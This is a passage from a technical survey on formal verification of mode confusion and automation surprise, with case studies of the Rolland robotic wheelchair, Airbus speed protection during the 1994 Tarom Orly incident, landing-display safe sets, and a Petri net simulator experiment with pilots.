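The theorem also concerns signals sent to a display, which pilots can overlook, as the crew of flight 214 overlooked HOLD. A failed proof would be more useful to a designer because it would identify two configurations that even an attentive pilot could not tell apart.

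### Which features actually confuse pilots

The tools find features that might confuse someone, but people have to decide which ones are likely to. Miller and Potts recommended judging each case separately, because a feature that looks like a fault may have a good reason. For example, the flight director switch normally turns off both the guidance cues and the mode names, but it turns off only the cues if the autopilot is engaged. This inconsistency exists because regulations require the mode names to stay visible while the autopilot is flying the aircraft.

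Some features on the list may help operators. Miller and Potts thought that turning the vertical speed wheel might be an intuitive way to leave altitude hold. Joshi and colleagues point out that side effects are often convenient shortcuts, as when selecting one of a system's functions also switches the system on. An operator who expects that shortcut would be confused if it were missing.

Designers can't remove all indirect mode changes either. Without them, an autopilot flying towards a navigation signal could start following it only if the pilot gave a command at the right moment. As Joshi and colleagues wrote, such changes are a natural consequence of delegating tasks to automation. Designers can make them fewer or more noticeable, but automation with none would do hardly anything by itself.

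The number of these features is therefore a poor measure of how confusing a system is. The proportion that confuse pilots in a simulator would be a better one, but the project did not measure this. Joshi and colleagues said only that, for an actual system, engineers, pilots and human factors experts could review the candidates more closely.

Rodriguez wrote in his master's thesis that human experts, rather than automated tools, find most of the significant errors in formal specifications of complex systems. The roll mode study suggests a division of labour, because the experts needed the tools to list every way into the mode but had to judge for themselves which ways mattered.

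The search also covers some of Leveson's categories much better than others. Butler and colleagues expected defining inconsistent behaviour precisely to take a long time, and they formalised only simple examples, such as a button that works as an on/off switch in some modes but not in others. Joshi and colleagues could examine ignored button presses but not limits on continuous inputs such as the throttles, because their model had no continuous inputs. Their model also left out the calculations that turn a mode into pitch and roll commands. An analyst would need to model these to find the missing pitch protection that contributed to the Toulouse accident.

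A search of the specification also cannot find errors in what pilots are taught. Rodriguez and colleagues compared a pilot's guide with the specification of their MD-11-like system and found that the two gave different conditions for the change from cruise to early descent. Neither condition is necessarily confusing in itself, so a search for confusing features could find no problem in the specification while pilots kept learning the wrong rule.

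## The Bremen wheelchair: a mental model taken from an interview

Bredereke and Lankenau, then at the University of Bremen, based their user model on an interview with a driver of Rolland, a robotic wheelchair that shares control with the person sitting in it. Rushby wrote his MD-88 user model himself, and Combéfis took one from a microwave oven's manual. Bredereke and Lankenau also defined mode confusion mathematically, and their definition includes what the driver can see and feel.

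### A wheelchair that shares the steering

Rolland is a commercial power wheelchair with added sensors and a computer. According to Lankenau (2001), *Avoiding Mode Confusion in Service Robots*, it has 27 sonar sensors, a laser range finder and a top speed of 84 centimetres per second, about 3 km/h. The driver steers with a joystick. A safety module between the joystick and the motor passes harmless commands through unchanged and stops the chair if it is about to hit something.

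Another program steers around obstacles. It projects the path that the joystick command would produce and checks which side of the obstacle the path passes. If the right-hand post of a doorway is in the way and the path runs to the left of it, the program steers the chair through the doorway. If the path runs to the right, the program turns the chair away from the door. If the driver points the joystick straight at an obstacle, the program doesn't change the steering, because the driver may want to get close to the obstacle.

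The switch to obstacle avoidance is an indirect mode change. A driver who missed it would probably keep the joystick where it was, and the chair would be on the wrong heading after passing the obstacle. The designers therefore made the chair return to its original heading if the joystick has not moved, so a driver can get through a crowded corridor by holding the joystick forward. The driver does not need to be told about the mode change, because the chair ends up going where an inattentive driver would expect.

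### What earlier definitions left open

Bredereke and Lankenau surveyed the literature and found no rigorous definition of a mode or of mode confusion. Sarter and Woods, following Norman, described an erroneous action that would have suited a different mode, but did not say what makes an action erroneous. Leveson's group attributed mode confusion to "divergent controller models" without specifying what counts as divergence. For example, two models might allow the same sequences of events but differ on whether an event has to happen.

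They also thought that model-checking studies were too strict in generally requiring the user model and the machine model to be equivalent. A person who knows they are unsure what a machine will do will not be surprised by any outcome they consider possible. For example, a driver may not know exactly when the chair will respond and be content with any moment within some limit. They wanted a weaker relation, and suspected that other researchers insisted on equivalence because of their tools, since only one model checker, FDR, could test the weaker one.

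### Traces, refusals and refinement

That relation comes from CSP, a mathematical notation that describes a system by the events it takes part in. A trace is a sequence of events that the system can go through. A refusal set is a set of events that the system may block after a trace. In CSP, a failure is a trace paired with a refusal set, and it doesn't imply a malfunction.

Suppose someone dials a number and expects to hear either a ringing tone or a busy tone, without knowing which. After the trace "dial", their mental model allows the phone to refuse the ringing tone or the busy tone, but not both. It also rules out the phone's own bell. Three phones behave differently:

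| After dialling, the phone | Does something the user ruled out? | Withholds something the user counted on? | Surprise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the ringing tone | No | No | No |
| Stays silent | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gives the busy tone, then rings its own bell | Yes | No | Yes |

Comparing only the traces would miss the silent phone, because a trace that stops after "dial" is the beginning of a sequence the user expects. Comparing the refusals as well reveals the problem.

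A system *P* is a failure refinement of a specification *S*, written *S* ⊑ *P*, when both of these conditions hold:

traces(*P*) ⊆ traces(*S*)

failures(*P*) ⊆ failures(*S*)

Engineers normally use refinement to check that a product meets its design document. In *A Rigorous View of Mode Confusion*, Bredereke and Lankenau (2002) replace the design document with the user's mental model, and require the machine as the user perceives it to meet that specification. Their motto was "The user must not be surprised".

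### Adding the driver's senses

The full definition has four parts:

- REQ is the required behaviour of the chair and its surroundings.
- SENSE translates events in the world into events in the driver's mind. It can lose events or delay them.
- REQᴹ is the driver's mental model of that behaviour.
- SENSEᴹ is what the driver believes about their own senses.

SENSE(REQ) is therefore what the driver perceives, and SENSEᴹ(REQᴹ) is what the driver expects to perceive. An automation surprise occurs exactly when the perceived behaviour is not a failure refinement of the expected behaviour:

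SENSEᴹ(REQᴹ) ⋢ SENSE(REQ)

For mode confusion, the condition is the same, but each part covers only what matters for safety, which a small *s* marks here:

SENSEᴹₛ(REQᴹₛ) ⋢ SENSEₛ(REQₛ)

This restriction also determines what counts as a mode. A chair about to steer at 30 degrees and one about to steer at 35 degrees are in different states, but they are in the same mode if the difference does not affect obstacle avoidance. Two states belong to different modes only if the chair could later behave differently in a way that matters for safety.

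Any safety-relevant surprise then counts as mode confusion, including one caused by a wrong belief about a mode's rules. This definition is broader than Rushby's, in which the operator has lost track of the mode. Bredereke's *On Preventing Telephony Feature Interactions which are Shared-Control Mode Confusions* drops the restriction to safety and finds 12 mode confusion problems in a telephone industry benchmark of 22 examples in which one feature interferes with another.

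Degani and Heymann's masked events also represent imperfect perception. SENSEᴹ adds the possibility that people are wrong about what they can perceive, as when a driver assumes they can see every obstacle near enough to matter.

A weakness of the one-way test is that it never counts people as confused if they expect that anything could happen. Bredereke and Lankenau accepted that very uncertain mental models are hard to use, because the driver has to keep track of many possible outcomes, but they treated this as a separate problem. *State Event Models for the Formal Analysis of Human-Machine Interactions* (Combéfis, Giannakopoulou and Pecheur, 2014) presents the full-control test as a test of controllability more generally. This test is stricter about commands, so a driver with no idea what the joystick does would fail it.

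### Two descriptions of one chair

The driver in the interview was Lankenau himself. He had driven Rolland extensively and could write down his expectations directly in CSP, so the researchers did not need a standard interview. He had also seen the chair's source code, but they said he did not use this knowledge while driving.

The interviewee's mental model had four parts: halted, under the driver's control, avoiding an obstacle, and steering back. The software is instead structured as a loop that reads the sensors, chooses a routine and sets the motors. No requirements document existed, so the researchers reconstructed the requirements from the C++ code. They wrote down the mental model first so that a fresh reading of the code would not influence it.

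The detailed descriptions had far too many states for FDR to compare, so they simplified both. Speed commands from −42 to 84 centimetres per second became "standstill", "slow" and "fast". They kept only the closest obstacle on the chair's current path. Bredereke's 2002 slides, *A Rigorous View of Mode Confusion*, give the length of the specifications as 1,200 lines. The later paper gives about 1,400 lines with comments, or 720 without. In one comparison, FDR explored roughly 100,000 states and 300,000 transitions.

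### The confusions they found

They found one problem before running the checker, when they had to write down what the driver can see. In a forward curve, the back of the chair swings outwards and can hit an obstacle beside the chair and behind the driver's head. The sensors detect the obstacle, and the software brakes or changes course for no reason that the driver can see.

FDR later found the same problem. In its counterexample, the driver pushes the joystick fully forward and to the right, and the chair turns right at full speed. The driver sees an obstacle on the left at a safe distance, and the chair suddenly stops because of a second, closer obstacle out of view. The driver thinks the chair is under manual control, but it is in avoidance mode. The researchers proposed a light that is on whenever the chair is avoiding an obstacle or steering back.

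The checker also found a problem the researchers had not expected, caused by the driver's senses working at different speeds. A driver feels the joystick's position almost at once but may take longer to feel the chair move. In the counterexample, the driver pushes the joystick forward and expects to feel the chair accelerate, but has time to push it to the right before feeling anything. The chair has responded correctly, but the driver has not felt it yet. The researchers did not consider this serious at wheelchair speed, but they noted that it could affect most systems with shared control, including cockpits, where a pilot may take in one instrument sooner than another.

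The other new problem was that Lankenau wrongly believed the wheels straightened whenever the commanded speed was zero. The driver can turn them while the chair is standing still. This matters when an obstacle is close in front, because a driver who begins to steer only after the chair moves will make a wider turn and may hit it. The researchers attributed the belief to the kind of simplification through experience that Javaux had described in pilots.

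Bredereke's slides mention another mismatch that the 2005 paper omits. The chair steers back after an obstacle unless the joystick has moved, but the simplified mental model did not handle the old joystick position correctly. This is probably because a few coarse joystick positions cannot represent a small movement.

Once they had resolved these problems, FDR found no others, but this result depends heavily on how they resolved them. They corrected Lankenau's belief about the wheels, and they assumed that the chair responds slowly enough for the delays in his senses not to matter. For the hidden obstacle, they changed SENSEᴹ so that he knew he could not see behind him. Yet elsewhere in the paper, they wrote that teaching users about the limits of their senses has little potential to prevent mode confusion. The result is therefore little evidence of how drivers would fare without the light,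 even drivers who know about their blind spot.

### Causes and design rules

Since the definition has separate parts, an analyst can ask which of them went wrong. Bredereke and Lankenau identified three causes in 2002 and added mistakes in applying correct knowledge in the later paper. Each leads to one or more design rules:

| Cause | Example | Design rule |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect knowledge of the system | The driver believes that the wheels straighten at a standstill | Write down the requirements explicitly and rigorously, so that manuals can be complete |
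| Incorrect simplification of that knowledge to what matters for safety | The driver leaves out how moving the joystick affects steering back | Document the safety-relevant requirements separately, or mark them clearly |
| Incorrect observation, for physical reasons | An obstacle is behind the driver's head | Check that the user can sense every safety-relevant event, and add a signal where they cannot |
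| Incorrect observation, for psychological reasons | The user hears a signal but does not register it | Check that every safety-relevant event reliably reaches the user's awareness |
| Mistakes in applying correct knowledge | The user forgets which mode is active | Avoid choices inside the machine that the user cannot predict, or signal each one |

These causes describe what went wrong between the design and a person, whereas Leveson's categories describe features of the design alone. The causes are more useful for choosing a repair if the analyst can find out which one applies.

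The 2002 paper includes a test for the cause of a mismatch. If the mismatch would disappear with perfect senses, the cause is observation; if it would remain unchanged, the cause is knowledge. If the detailed descriptions match but the safety-relevant ones do not, the cause is simplification.

Flight 214 shows a limitation of the test. The pilot both missed the word HOLD and misunderstood the autothrottle, so the test would classify his surprise as a knowledge problem. An airline that corrected only the training would still have pilots who overlooked the display.

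The documentation rule may also be less effective than it seems. Bredereke and Lankenau thought an up-to-date requirements document could have prevented the confusion about the wheels. But Lankenau held the wrong belief even though he had seen the source code, which is more exact than any such document.

### What one driver can support

The researchers said they conducted a "naive user interview" to show that the method worked on a problem of practical size, and it did. The checker also found something that surprised someone who knew the chair well, so that finding did not depend on hindsight.

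It is less certain whether Lankenau's error would have affected his driving. The researchers acknowledged that people may say they believe one thing and act on another. He might have turned the wheels at a standstill every day but not thought of it when he wrote down the rules. They could have checked by parking him facing a nearby obstacle and watching how he used the joystick. Eliciting his beliefs differently might also have produced a different model. *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), a workshop proposal, warns that each elicitation method makes its own assumptions about what a mental model is, so results from different methods are hard to compare.

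Interviewing an expert is also a poor way to learn a novice's mental model. A first-time user might have no belief about the wheels but be baffled by avoidance manoeuvres that Lankenau took for granted. Bredereke argued that designers need representative mental models, not an accurate account of any individual's, but one interview cannot show whether a model is representative.

A later study of Rolland suggests how much other drivers could differ. In *Modelling User Behaviour While Driving an Intelligent Wheelchair* (2010), Fischer, Hui and colleagues reported tests with twelve people who had various physical and cognitive impairments. The researchers analysed 21 situations in which the safety software intervened for four drivers who had lost half of their visual field. In 12 of these, the driver steered away from an obstacle they could see and towards one on their blind side. The refinement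 definition could represent such drivers with a different SENSE, but the analyst would have to run the comparison again, and the clean result for Lankenau would not apply to them.

Fischer and colleagues also saw two kinds of mode confusion that the mental model from the interview did not include. The first occurred when drivers changed direction several times in quick succession, which left the free-swivelling front wheels at odd angles. Drivers did not know the wheels' position, and the chair did not go where they pointed the joystick. The second followed an intervention by the safety software. Almost all the drivers tried to regain control. When the chair did not move as they expected, they gave arbitrary commands or pushed the joystick hard, which made the chair's movement even less predictable. A user model that contains only expectations cannot show how people behave when those expectations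 fail.

These results do not directly test the earlier analysis, because by then the chair had different sensors and its safety software braked without steering around obstacles. Some participants also set off as many as 5,600 interventions in one run, so drivers would probably have stopped paying attention to a warning light that came on each time.

Drivers can also trust a chair they find hard to predict. In *Smart Wheelchair with Semi- and Fully Autonomous Navigation*, Mandel, Janssen and colleagues (2026) tested a newer chair with 16 drivers and 36 people walking or standing around it. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants gave it an average of 2.4 for being secure but only 1.2 for being predictable, the third-lowest of 26 ratings. Four of the five journeys were fully autonomous, so the ratings mostly concern a chair that chose its own route.

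The same group tried to replace the program that plans the chair's immediate movements with a neural network trained on about 35 hours of real-world data, but the network was not stable enough for prolonged use. The researchers discovered Lankenau's mistake about the wheels because they could read the correct rule in the C++ code. A trained network contains no such rule, so if a later version succeeds, an analyst will have to reconstruct how the chair behaves as well as what the driver believes about it.

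## Airbus speed protection: surprises that depend on continuous flight dynamics

The models of the wheelchair and the MD-88 leave out exact speeds. Such models work when modes change because someone presses a button or the aircraft nears a target, but other mode changes depend on exact quantities. On an Airbus approaching Paris in 1994, two knots of excess speed for two seconds was enough to cause a mode change.

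### Two knots over the limit

Several Airbus models of the time had a speed protection function that changed the autopilot's vertical mode if the aircraft was flying too fast. Bass, Feigh and colleagues (2011), in *Formal Modeling and Analysis for Interactive Hybrid Systems*, describe the A320's version. In flight path angle mode, the aircraft descends at the angle the pilot has selected, even if its speed rises above the selected speed. If the speed exceeds the maximum for the current flap setting, the automation switches to an "open" mode, which gives priority to speed:

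if mode = flight path angle **and** airspeed > maximum speed:

- new mode = open climb, if selected altitude > current altitude
- new mode = open descent, otherwise

During an approach, pilots generally set the selected altitude to the one they would climb to if they abandoned the landing. Once the aircraft is below that altitude, flying too fast in a descent makes it climb at maximum thrust. The pilot of flight 214 met a similar climb after selecting flight level change himself, whereas the Airbus mode change is indirect, because the pilot doesn't select the new mode.

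The incident involved Tarom flight 381, an Airbus A310 from Bucharest with 186 people on board. BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, describes the sequence in its *Report on the incident on 24 September 1994 during approach to Orly*. The captain had disconnected the autopilot but left the autothrottle on. When an altitude alert sounded, the first officer set the selected altitude to 4,000 feet, which the investigators considered premature.

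At about 1,700 feet and 195 knots, the captain asked for more flap. Moving the flap lever immediately lowered the speed limit from 210 to 195 knots, before the flaps had extended. The speed rose briefly to 197 knots, perhaps because of turbulence. The vertical mode changed to climb, and the thrust levers began to advance.

The crew did not notice the mode change. Twenty-two seconds later, the captain expressed astonishment at the aircraft's behavior. He pulled the levers back, and one of the pilots, probably the captain, unintentionally held down a switch that trimmed the aircraft fully nose-up. Most of the captain's experience was on the BAC 1-11, which has its autopilot disconnect button in the same place, so he may have been trying to disconnect an autopilot that was already off. After the levers moved forward again, the nose rose to 60 degrees. The aircraft stalled at about 4,100 feet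 and came within about 800 feet of the ground before the crew regained control. Nobody was injured.

The crew were confused about two modes. They had missed the change to climb, and the captain doubted that the autopilot was off. On the second approach, speed protection changed the mode again, this time because the aircraft was too slow. The crew apparently missed that change too, but the autothrottle was off by then, so it added no thrust.

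According to the Aviation Safety Network, the investigators blamed both the crew's handling of the approach and their difficulty in understanding the autothrottle. Bass and colleagues report that Airbus changed the logic after this and several similar incidents. The aircraft now stays in flight path angle mode and adjusts the angle to keep its speed below the maximum.

### Adding the aircraft to the model

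Crow and colleagues had already analysed the A320's speed protection in 2000, using the same approach as Rushby's MD-88 study. Bass and colleagues, who included Rushby, accepted the objection that this analysis did not model the aircraft itself. Pilots often do not know what state the automation is in, so a real surprise is a mismatch between what they expect and what the aircraft does.

A hybrid model combines modes with continuous quantities such as speed and altitude. Each mode has its own differential equations, which determine how the quantities change over time. For example, an aircraft with its flaps extended needs different equations from one with its flaps retracted. A simulator can solve such equations accurately, but only for one flight at a time. A model checker cannot list every state, because altitude alone can take infinitely many values. In 2011, the methods for exploring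 hybrid models exhaustively could seldom handle more than five continuous variables.

Bass and colleagues replaced the equations with relational abstractions, which limit how quantities can change without calculating exactly how they do. One example is:

if pitch > 0, then later altitude > current altitude

This relation applies to any later moment, provided the pitch and flap setting stay the same. It does not specify how fast the aircraft climbs or how much time passes, so the model allows many flights that no aircraft could make. As with Rushby's MD-88 model, this extra behaviour can cause false alarms but cannot hide a surprise, as long as the model also allows everything the real aircraft can do.

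That condition is easy to break. Bass and colleagues acknowledged that an aircraft in a downdraft might descend with positive pitch. Aircraft also commonly descend towards a runway with their noses slightly above the horizon, so the relation is reasonable only if "pitch" means the direction of flight rather than the angle of the nose. Sound relations can be derived from the full equations, but this is computationally difficult, so the researchers relied on their own judgement.

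To search the model, they used bounded model checking, which looks for a violation within a fixed number of steps, *k*. Let *I* be true of possible starting states, *T* of possible steps from one state to the next, and *P* of states with the desired property. The question is whether any sequence of states *s*₀ to *s*ₖ satisfies this formula:

*I*(*s*₀) **and** *T*(*s*₀, *s*₁) **and** … **and** *T*(*s*ₖ₋₁, *s*ₖ) **and not** (*P*(*s*₀) **and** … **and** *P*(*s*ₖ))

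A constraint solver looks for values that make the formula true. They used an SMT solver, which can handle real numbers as well as on/off values. Any solution is a counterexample trace. If there is none, the model has no violation within *k* steps, although a longer sequence might contain one. An extension called *k*-induction can sometimes prove that no violation exists at any length.

Two small state machines, called synchronous observers, run alongside the model. One rejects any sequence that breaks a relation. The other raises an alarm if the pilots' user model is in its "descend" state while the aircraft climbs by more than 90 feet in one step. The property to check is that no permitted sequence raises the alarm.

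The user model has only three states: climb, descend and level. In the lecture *Formal Models for Human-Machine Interactions* (2016), Rushby argued that any plausible mental model should let pilots predict whether their actions will make the aircraft climb or descend. This is a much weaker assumption about the pilot than those used in the MD-88 analysis.

### An impossible flight and a more plausible one

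The search found a violation in five steps and a fraction of a second. The airspeed jumped from 200 to 401 knots in a single step, which exceeded the 400-knot limit and triggered the climb. The airspeed later fell to zero, but the aircraft still climbed 91 feet.

No aircraft could do this, but the model did not limit how quickly speed could change. A solver can return any values that satisfy the formula, whether or not they are realistic. Here, the values it returned barely crossed the thresholds, with a speed of 401 knots against a limit of 400 and a climb of 91 feet against an alarm at 90.

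Bass and colleagues then limited changes in airspeed to 10 knots per step and tied altitude more closely to pitch. The next search produced this counterexample, in which the selected altitude is 3,291 feet throughout:

| Step | Pilots expect | Autopilot mode | Flaps | Speed limit (knots) | Airspeed (knots) | Altitude (feet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Level flight | Other | Retracted | 400 | 200 | 3,000 |
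| 2 | Descent | Flight path angle | Retracted | 400 | 201 | 2,989 |
| 3 | Descent | Flight path angle | Extended | 180 | 200 | 2,988 |
| 4 | Descent | Open climb | Extended | 180 | 201 | 2,989 |
| 5 | Descent | Open climb | Extended | 180 | 200 | 2,990 |
| 6 | Descent | Open climb | Extended | 180 | 190 | 3,291 |

In the model, as on flight 381, extending the flaps lowers the speed limit below the current speed, and the selected altitude is above the aircraft. The modelled pilots never check their speed before extending the flaps, so they exceed the limit by 20 knots. The Tarom crew waited until they reached 195 knots and still exceeded it by two knots.

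Parts of this flight are still impossible. The aircraft gains 301 feet in the last step at a pitch of 0.02 degrees. A climb at that angle would take about 40 minutes at 200 knots. The new relations set a minimum for the climb but no maximum. The researchers acknowledged that the angles were implausible, and they had chosen the speed limits somewhat arbitrarily, without knowing the real ones. The counterexample still shows the order of events that leads to the surprise.

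More constraints would make the numbers more realistic. Some would describe how aircraft fly, while others would only steer the solver towards a convincing example. Bass and colleagues suggested keeping the two kinds in separate observers. The separation matters most if a later search finds no surprises, because a constraint added for convenience could have excluded a real flight that ends in one.

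The model also differs from the incident in who was flying. Bass and colleagues wrote that the Tarom pilots disconnected the autopilot in response to the mode change, but BEA found that the captain had disconnected it 57 seconds earlier. The autothrottle added thrust, but the autopilot was off and could not raise the nose. The counterexample reproduces the change to climb mode and the conflict with the crew's expectations, but not the steep climb and stall, which also required the trim movement.

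### Choosing which flights to simulate

Because the model is so crude, its counterexamples need checking in something more accurate. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) combines the search with a simulation in which agents act and interact over time. According to Rushby, the simulator, Work Models that Compute, reproduced the scenario from the second counterexample. Analysts can thus use the search to choose which flights to simulate in detail.

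In *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Human Performance Simulation* (2014), the same researchers found the Tarom surprise with both methods, and the simulation also found additional surprises associated with the same logic. A model checker detects only violations of the property it is given, so checking for unexpected climbs will not reveal other kinds of surprise.

The Tarom surprise tested the method on a known problem rather than predicting a new one, because Airbus had already corrected the logic. The additional surprises are somewhat better evidence that the method could help designers, although they came from a function already known to cause trouble.

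Houser, Bolton and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, starting with a simulated run and using formal checking to search around it for conditions in which people would have too much to do or would need the same resource at once.

### Does the display show which actions are safe?

An aircraft can also do exactly what its pilot asks and still exceed its limits. Meeko Oishi, Claire Tomlin and colleagues asked whether a display gives the pilot enough information to prevent this. They treated the display as a discrete abstraction of a hybrid system, because it reduces continuous ranges of speeds, angles and altitudes to a few indications.

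Oishi, Mitchell and colleagues (2008) introduce the idea in *Invariance-Preserving Abstractions of Hybrid Systems* with a car approaching a traffic light that has just turned yellow. The driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and can brake at 4 metres per second squared. The light stays yellow for 4 seconds, the junction is 10 metres long, and the speed limit is 24 metres per second.

At the speed limit, the car travels 36 metres while the driver reacts and another 72 while braking, so it needs 108 metres to stop. If the driver continues, the car covers 96 metres before the light turns red, so it clears the junction only if it was at most 86 metres away. Between 86 and 108 metres, the driver will break the law whatever they do. At other speeds and distances, the driver can safely brake, safely continue, or do either.

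The yellow light looks the same in all these cases. Oishi and colleagues designed a dashboard display with five messages: continue driving, slow to a stop, accelerate, accelerate or brake, and unsafe. A driver only needs to know which of these regions the car is in, not the exact distance.

### Landing or going around

Their larger example is the automatic landing of a big passenger jet. Just before touchdown, the autopilot raises the nose to slow the descent, a manoeuvre called a flare. If there is debris on the runway, the pilot has to abandon the landing and climb away, which pilots call a go-around. Oishi, Mitchell and colleagues, in *Hybrid Verification of an Interface for an Automatic Landing*, gave the modes these limits, with speeds converted here from metres per second:

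| Mode | Flap setting | Speed (knots) | Flight path angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flare | 30 | 108 to 170 | −6° to 0° |
| Go-around, maximum thrust | 20 | 124 to 190 | −6° to 0° |
| Go-around, landing gear up | 20 | 124 to 190 | 0° to 13.3° |

An aircraft at 115 knots is within the speed limits for the flare. If the pilot starts a go-around and immediately reduces the flaps from 30 to 20, as the standard procedure requires, the aircraft is too slow for its new flap setting.

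An aircraft within the limits may be about to leave them. If it is descending fast just above the runway, it may be too late for any combination of thrust and angle to prevent a hard landing. The researchers therefore calculated backwards from the limits to find every state from which the aircraft would leave them whatever the autopilot did. The remaining states form the safe set, also called the invariant set. With three continuous quantities (speed, flight path angle and altitude), a detailed calculation could take a day.

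The autopilot can keep the aircraft in the safe set until the pilot chooses another mode, which is the only way the aircraft can leave the set. Before a go-around, the aircraft therefore has to be in the safe sets for both the flare and the go-around. The calculations showed that in some states landing was safe but a go-around was not.

If the display shows only the mode, the pilot cannot distinguish these states from ones where both options are safe. As with Degani and Heymann's altitude capture, the same action in the same displayed mode can have different results. The researchers turned each region of each mode into a discrete state, then used Degani and Heymann's method to compare the resulting machine with a state machine of the display. The comparison can reveal error states and blocking states, as well as augmented states, in which the display indicates a transition that the aircraft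 cannot make.

In the 2008 version, the pilot could change the flaps, raise the landing gear and begin to climb in any order. This made the region for a safe go-around considerably larger, because the pilot could leave the flaps at 30 until the aircraft had gained speed. In some states, a pilot would leave the safe set by following the standard procedure but stay inside it by delaying the flap change.

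The discrete version of this system had 111 states. Oishi and colleagues reduced it to a proposed display that recommends actions and crosses out those that would make the aircraft unsafe. They wrote that tests in a commercial aircraft flight simulator confirmed that their method could predict problems with a display, but they gave no details.

Even a perfect display could not remove every danger, because to land, the aircraft must pass through states where a go-around is unsafe. The display could warn a pilot that the last chance for a safe go-around was approaching, but it could not provide a safe option if a vehicle drove onto the runway after that chance had passed.

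The method also assumes that pilots take in everything on the display and only choose between modes, leaving continuous control to the autopilot. Matni and Oishi later wrote that the approach does not work when a person also controls continuous inputs. On flight 381, the captain was moving the elevators and thrust levers by hand. If an analyst assumed the worst possible movements at every moment, hardly any state near the ground would count as safe.

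The events before the captain's struggle with the controls fit the method better. The crew could have known the selected altitude, the vertical mode and the new speed limit, but they would have had to combine all three to realise that lowering the flaps could trigger a climb. A display could have combined them and crossed out the next flap setting. However, at 195 knots the aircraft was at the limit but not over it, so the display would have needed a margin wide enough to allow for a gust.

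## Do the predicted conflicts surprise real pilots?

The analysts who modelled the MD-88 and the Airbus speed protection already knew which surprise they were looking for. In *Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation*, Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais (2014) instead designed an autopilot, searched a model of it for possible conflicts with the pilot, and then had ten pilots fly it in a simulator in Toulouse.

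### A token for the pilot and a token for the autopilot

A Petri net is a diagram of places, which represent conditions, and transitions, which represent events. A token in a place means its condition is true. A transition can fire only when every place leading into it holds a token, and firing moves the tokens to the next places.

In the Toulouse model, one token marks the autopilot's actual state and a second marks the state the pilot believes it is in. When the pilot selects a mode, both tokens move. When the autopilot changes mode by itself, the second token moves only if there is a signal and the pilot perceives it. The model assumes that the pilot knows the autopilot's rules and what every signal means, so the pilot's belief can become wrong only through a missed change.

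If the autopilot is flying level and begins to climb by itself, its token moves from "level" to "climb", while the pilot's token stays in "level". Any transition that needs both tokens in "level" can no longer fire. A real pilot could still press the button, but the analyst can see from the dead transition that the pilot's state no longer matches the autopilot's.

Pizziol and colleagues looked for dead transitions because they thought it hardly possible to list every inconsistent combination of belief and mode. Rushby had avoided such a list by using a single invariant, but he first had to work out what it meant for the MD-88's two machines to agree.

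The search of the new autopilot found three transitions that could become dead. In each case, the cause was a mode change that the pilot had not commanded and might not notice.

### Three conflicts in fifteen minutes

The researchers wrote a 15-minute flight that included all three conflicts:

- **Unwanted climb.** Soon after takeoff, a controller told the pilot to level off because another aircraft was 600 feet above. The aircraft was close to its maximum speed, and in that situation this autopilot climbs at 1,000 feet per minute to avoid going too fast. It therefore climbed towards the other aircraft. The display showed the new vertical speed in red.
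- **Disconnection.** At 10,700 feet, in a climb to 11,000, a jet stream pushed the aircraft briefly over its maximum speed and the autopilot disconnected. The overspeed alarm suppressed the sound that normally announces a disconnection, and the aircraft kept climbing.
- **Interrupted descent.** During a descent to 5,000 feet, the controller asked for a speed near the limit. The speed rule called for a climb, but the selected altitude was below the aircraft. Another rule, for contradictory settings, made the autopilot level off.

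The participants were general aviation pilots, who have less experience with automation than airline pilots, and their flying time ranged from 55 to 12,000 hours. They knew they would face abnormal situations. The researchers explained each unusual behaviour using a real flight in which it had confused the crew, and the pilots had to recite the autopilot's logic. The pilots also faced, explained and recovered from the critical situations during an hour of simulator training, and the test began straight afterwards.

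| Conflict | Pilots who faced it | Reacted to it in flight | Resolved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted climb | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Disconnection | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Interrupted descent | 9 | 8 | 1 |

A pilot had to stay within 100 feet of the intended altitude to resolve the unwanted climb, or within 500 feet of the intended path to resolve either of the other two conflicts. One pilot avoided the unwanted climb by reconfiguring the aircraft to slow it down. Another never flew fast enough to interrupt the descent.

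All eight pilots who climbed too high said afterwards that they had not noticed the mode change or the altitude error, although the researchers had recorded one of them reacting in flight. The pilots said they had been busy entering the controller's instructions.

The pilots did better with the disconnection because they were watching the altimeter as the aircraft neared its target. Even so, half of them took 18 seconds or more to do anything relevant, although they only needed to press the autopilot button. At 1,500 feet per minute, the aircraft would pass the 500-foot limit about 32 seconds after the disconnection. One of the three pilots who failed took 37 seconds to act. The other two failed despite acting within 9 seconds.

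In the interrupted descent, most pilots saw that something was wrong, but only one said he understood it. The others thought the autopilot had failed, although it was following its rules.

### What the Petri net could not predict

The pilots' success differed significantly between the three conflicts, although the Petri net represents all three in the same way. The net does not model how busy a pilot is or which instrument they are watching. Every pilot met the conflicts in the same order, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of each conflict from the effects of workload and practice.

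The model also treats a pilot as either aware or unaware of a mode change. In the interrupted descent, most pilots were aware of a change but wrong about its cause. Pizziol and colleagues suggested adding a third place for a pilot who misreads a signal, and proposed a version of the net that represents several possible beliefs at once.

The researchers wrote that their method produces no false positives, because it finds situations that may remain unresolved. The word "may" makes this claim hard to disprove. They had decided in advance to count their hypothesis as confirmed if some pilots failed to resolve a conflict. They also tested only the mode changes that the model had flagged. A stronger experiment would include automatic changes that the model had not flagged, to see whether those confused fewer pilots. The researchers acknowledged that the model might miss conflicts.

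The experiment gives better evidence about training. These pilots could recite the rules and had just practised the recoveries, but only one of nine resolved the unwanted climb. Sarter and Woods had also found that airline pilots had knowledge they could not apply when they needed it.

Pizziol and colleagues recommended changing the mode logic where possible. That would not work for the disconnection, because no autopilot can fly an aircraft outside its speed limits. For the interrupted descent, they suggested a message such as "Level-off because speed is excessive and vertical speed is inconsistent", which a computer could generate by tracing the events that led to the conflict. Dehais pursued real-time aids with other colleagues in *"Automation Surprise" in Aviation* (2015).

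### What airline pilots report

A simulator scenario designed to produce conflicts cannot show how often they occur on ordinary flights. De Boer and Hurts, in *Automation surprise*, asked 200 Dutch airline pilots about the last time they had wondered something like "What is it doing now?" They estimated that each pilot has about three such surprises a year. About 90% of the surprises the pilots described did not put the aircraft in an undesired state, and only one led to damage. At these rates, a pilot would have a surprise serious enough to report about once every three years.

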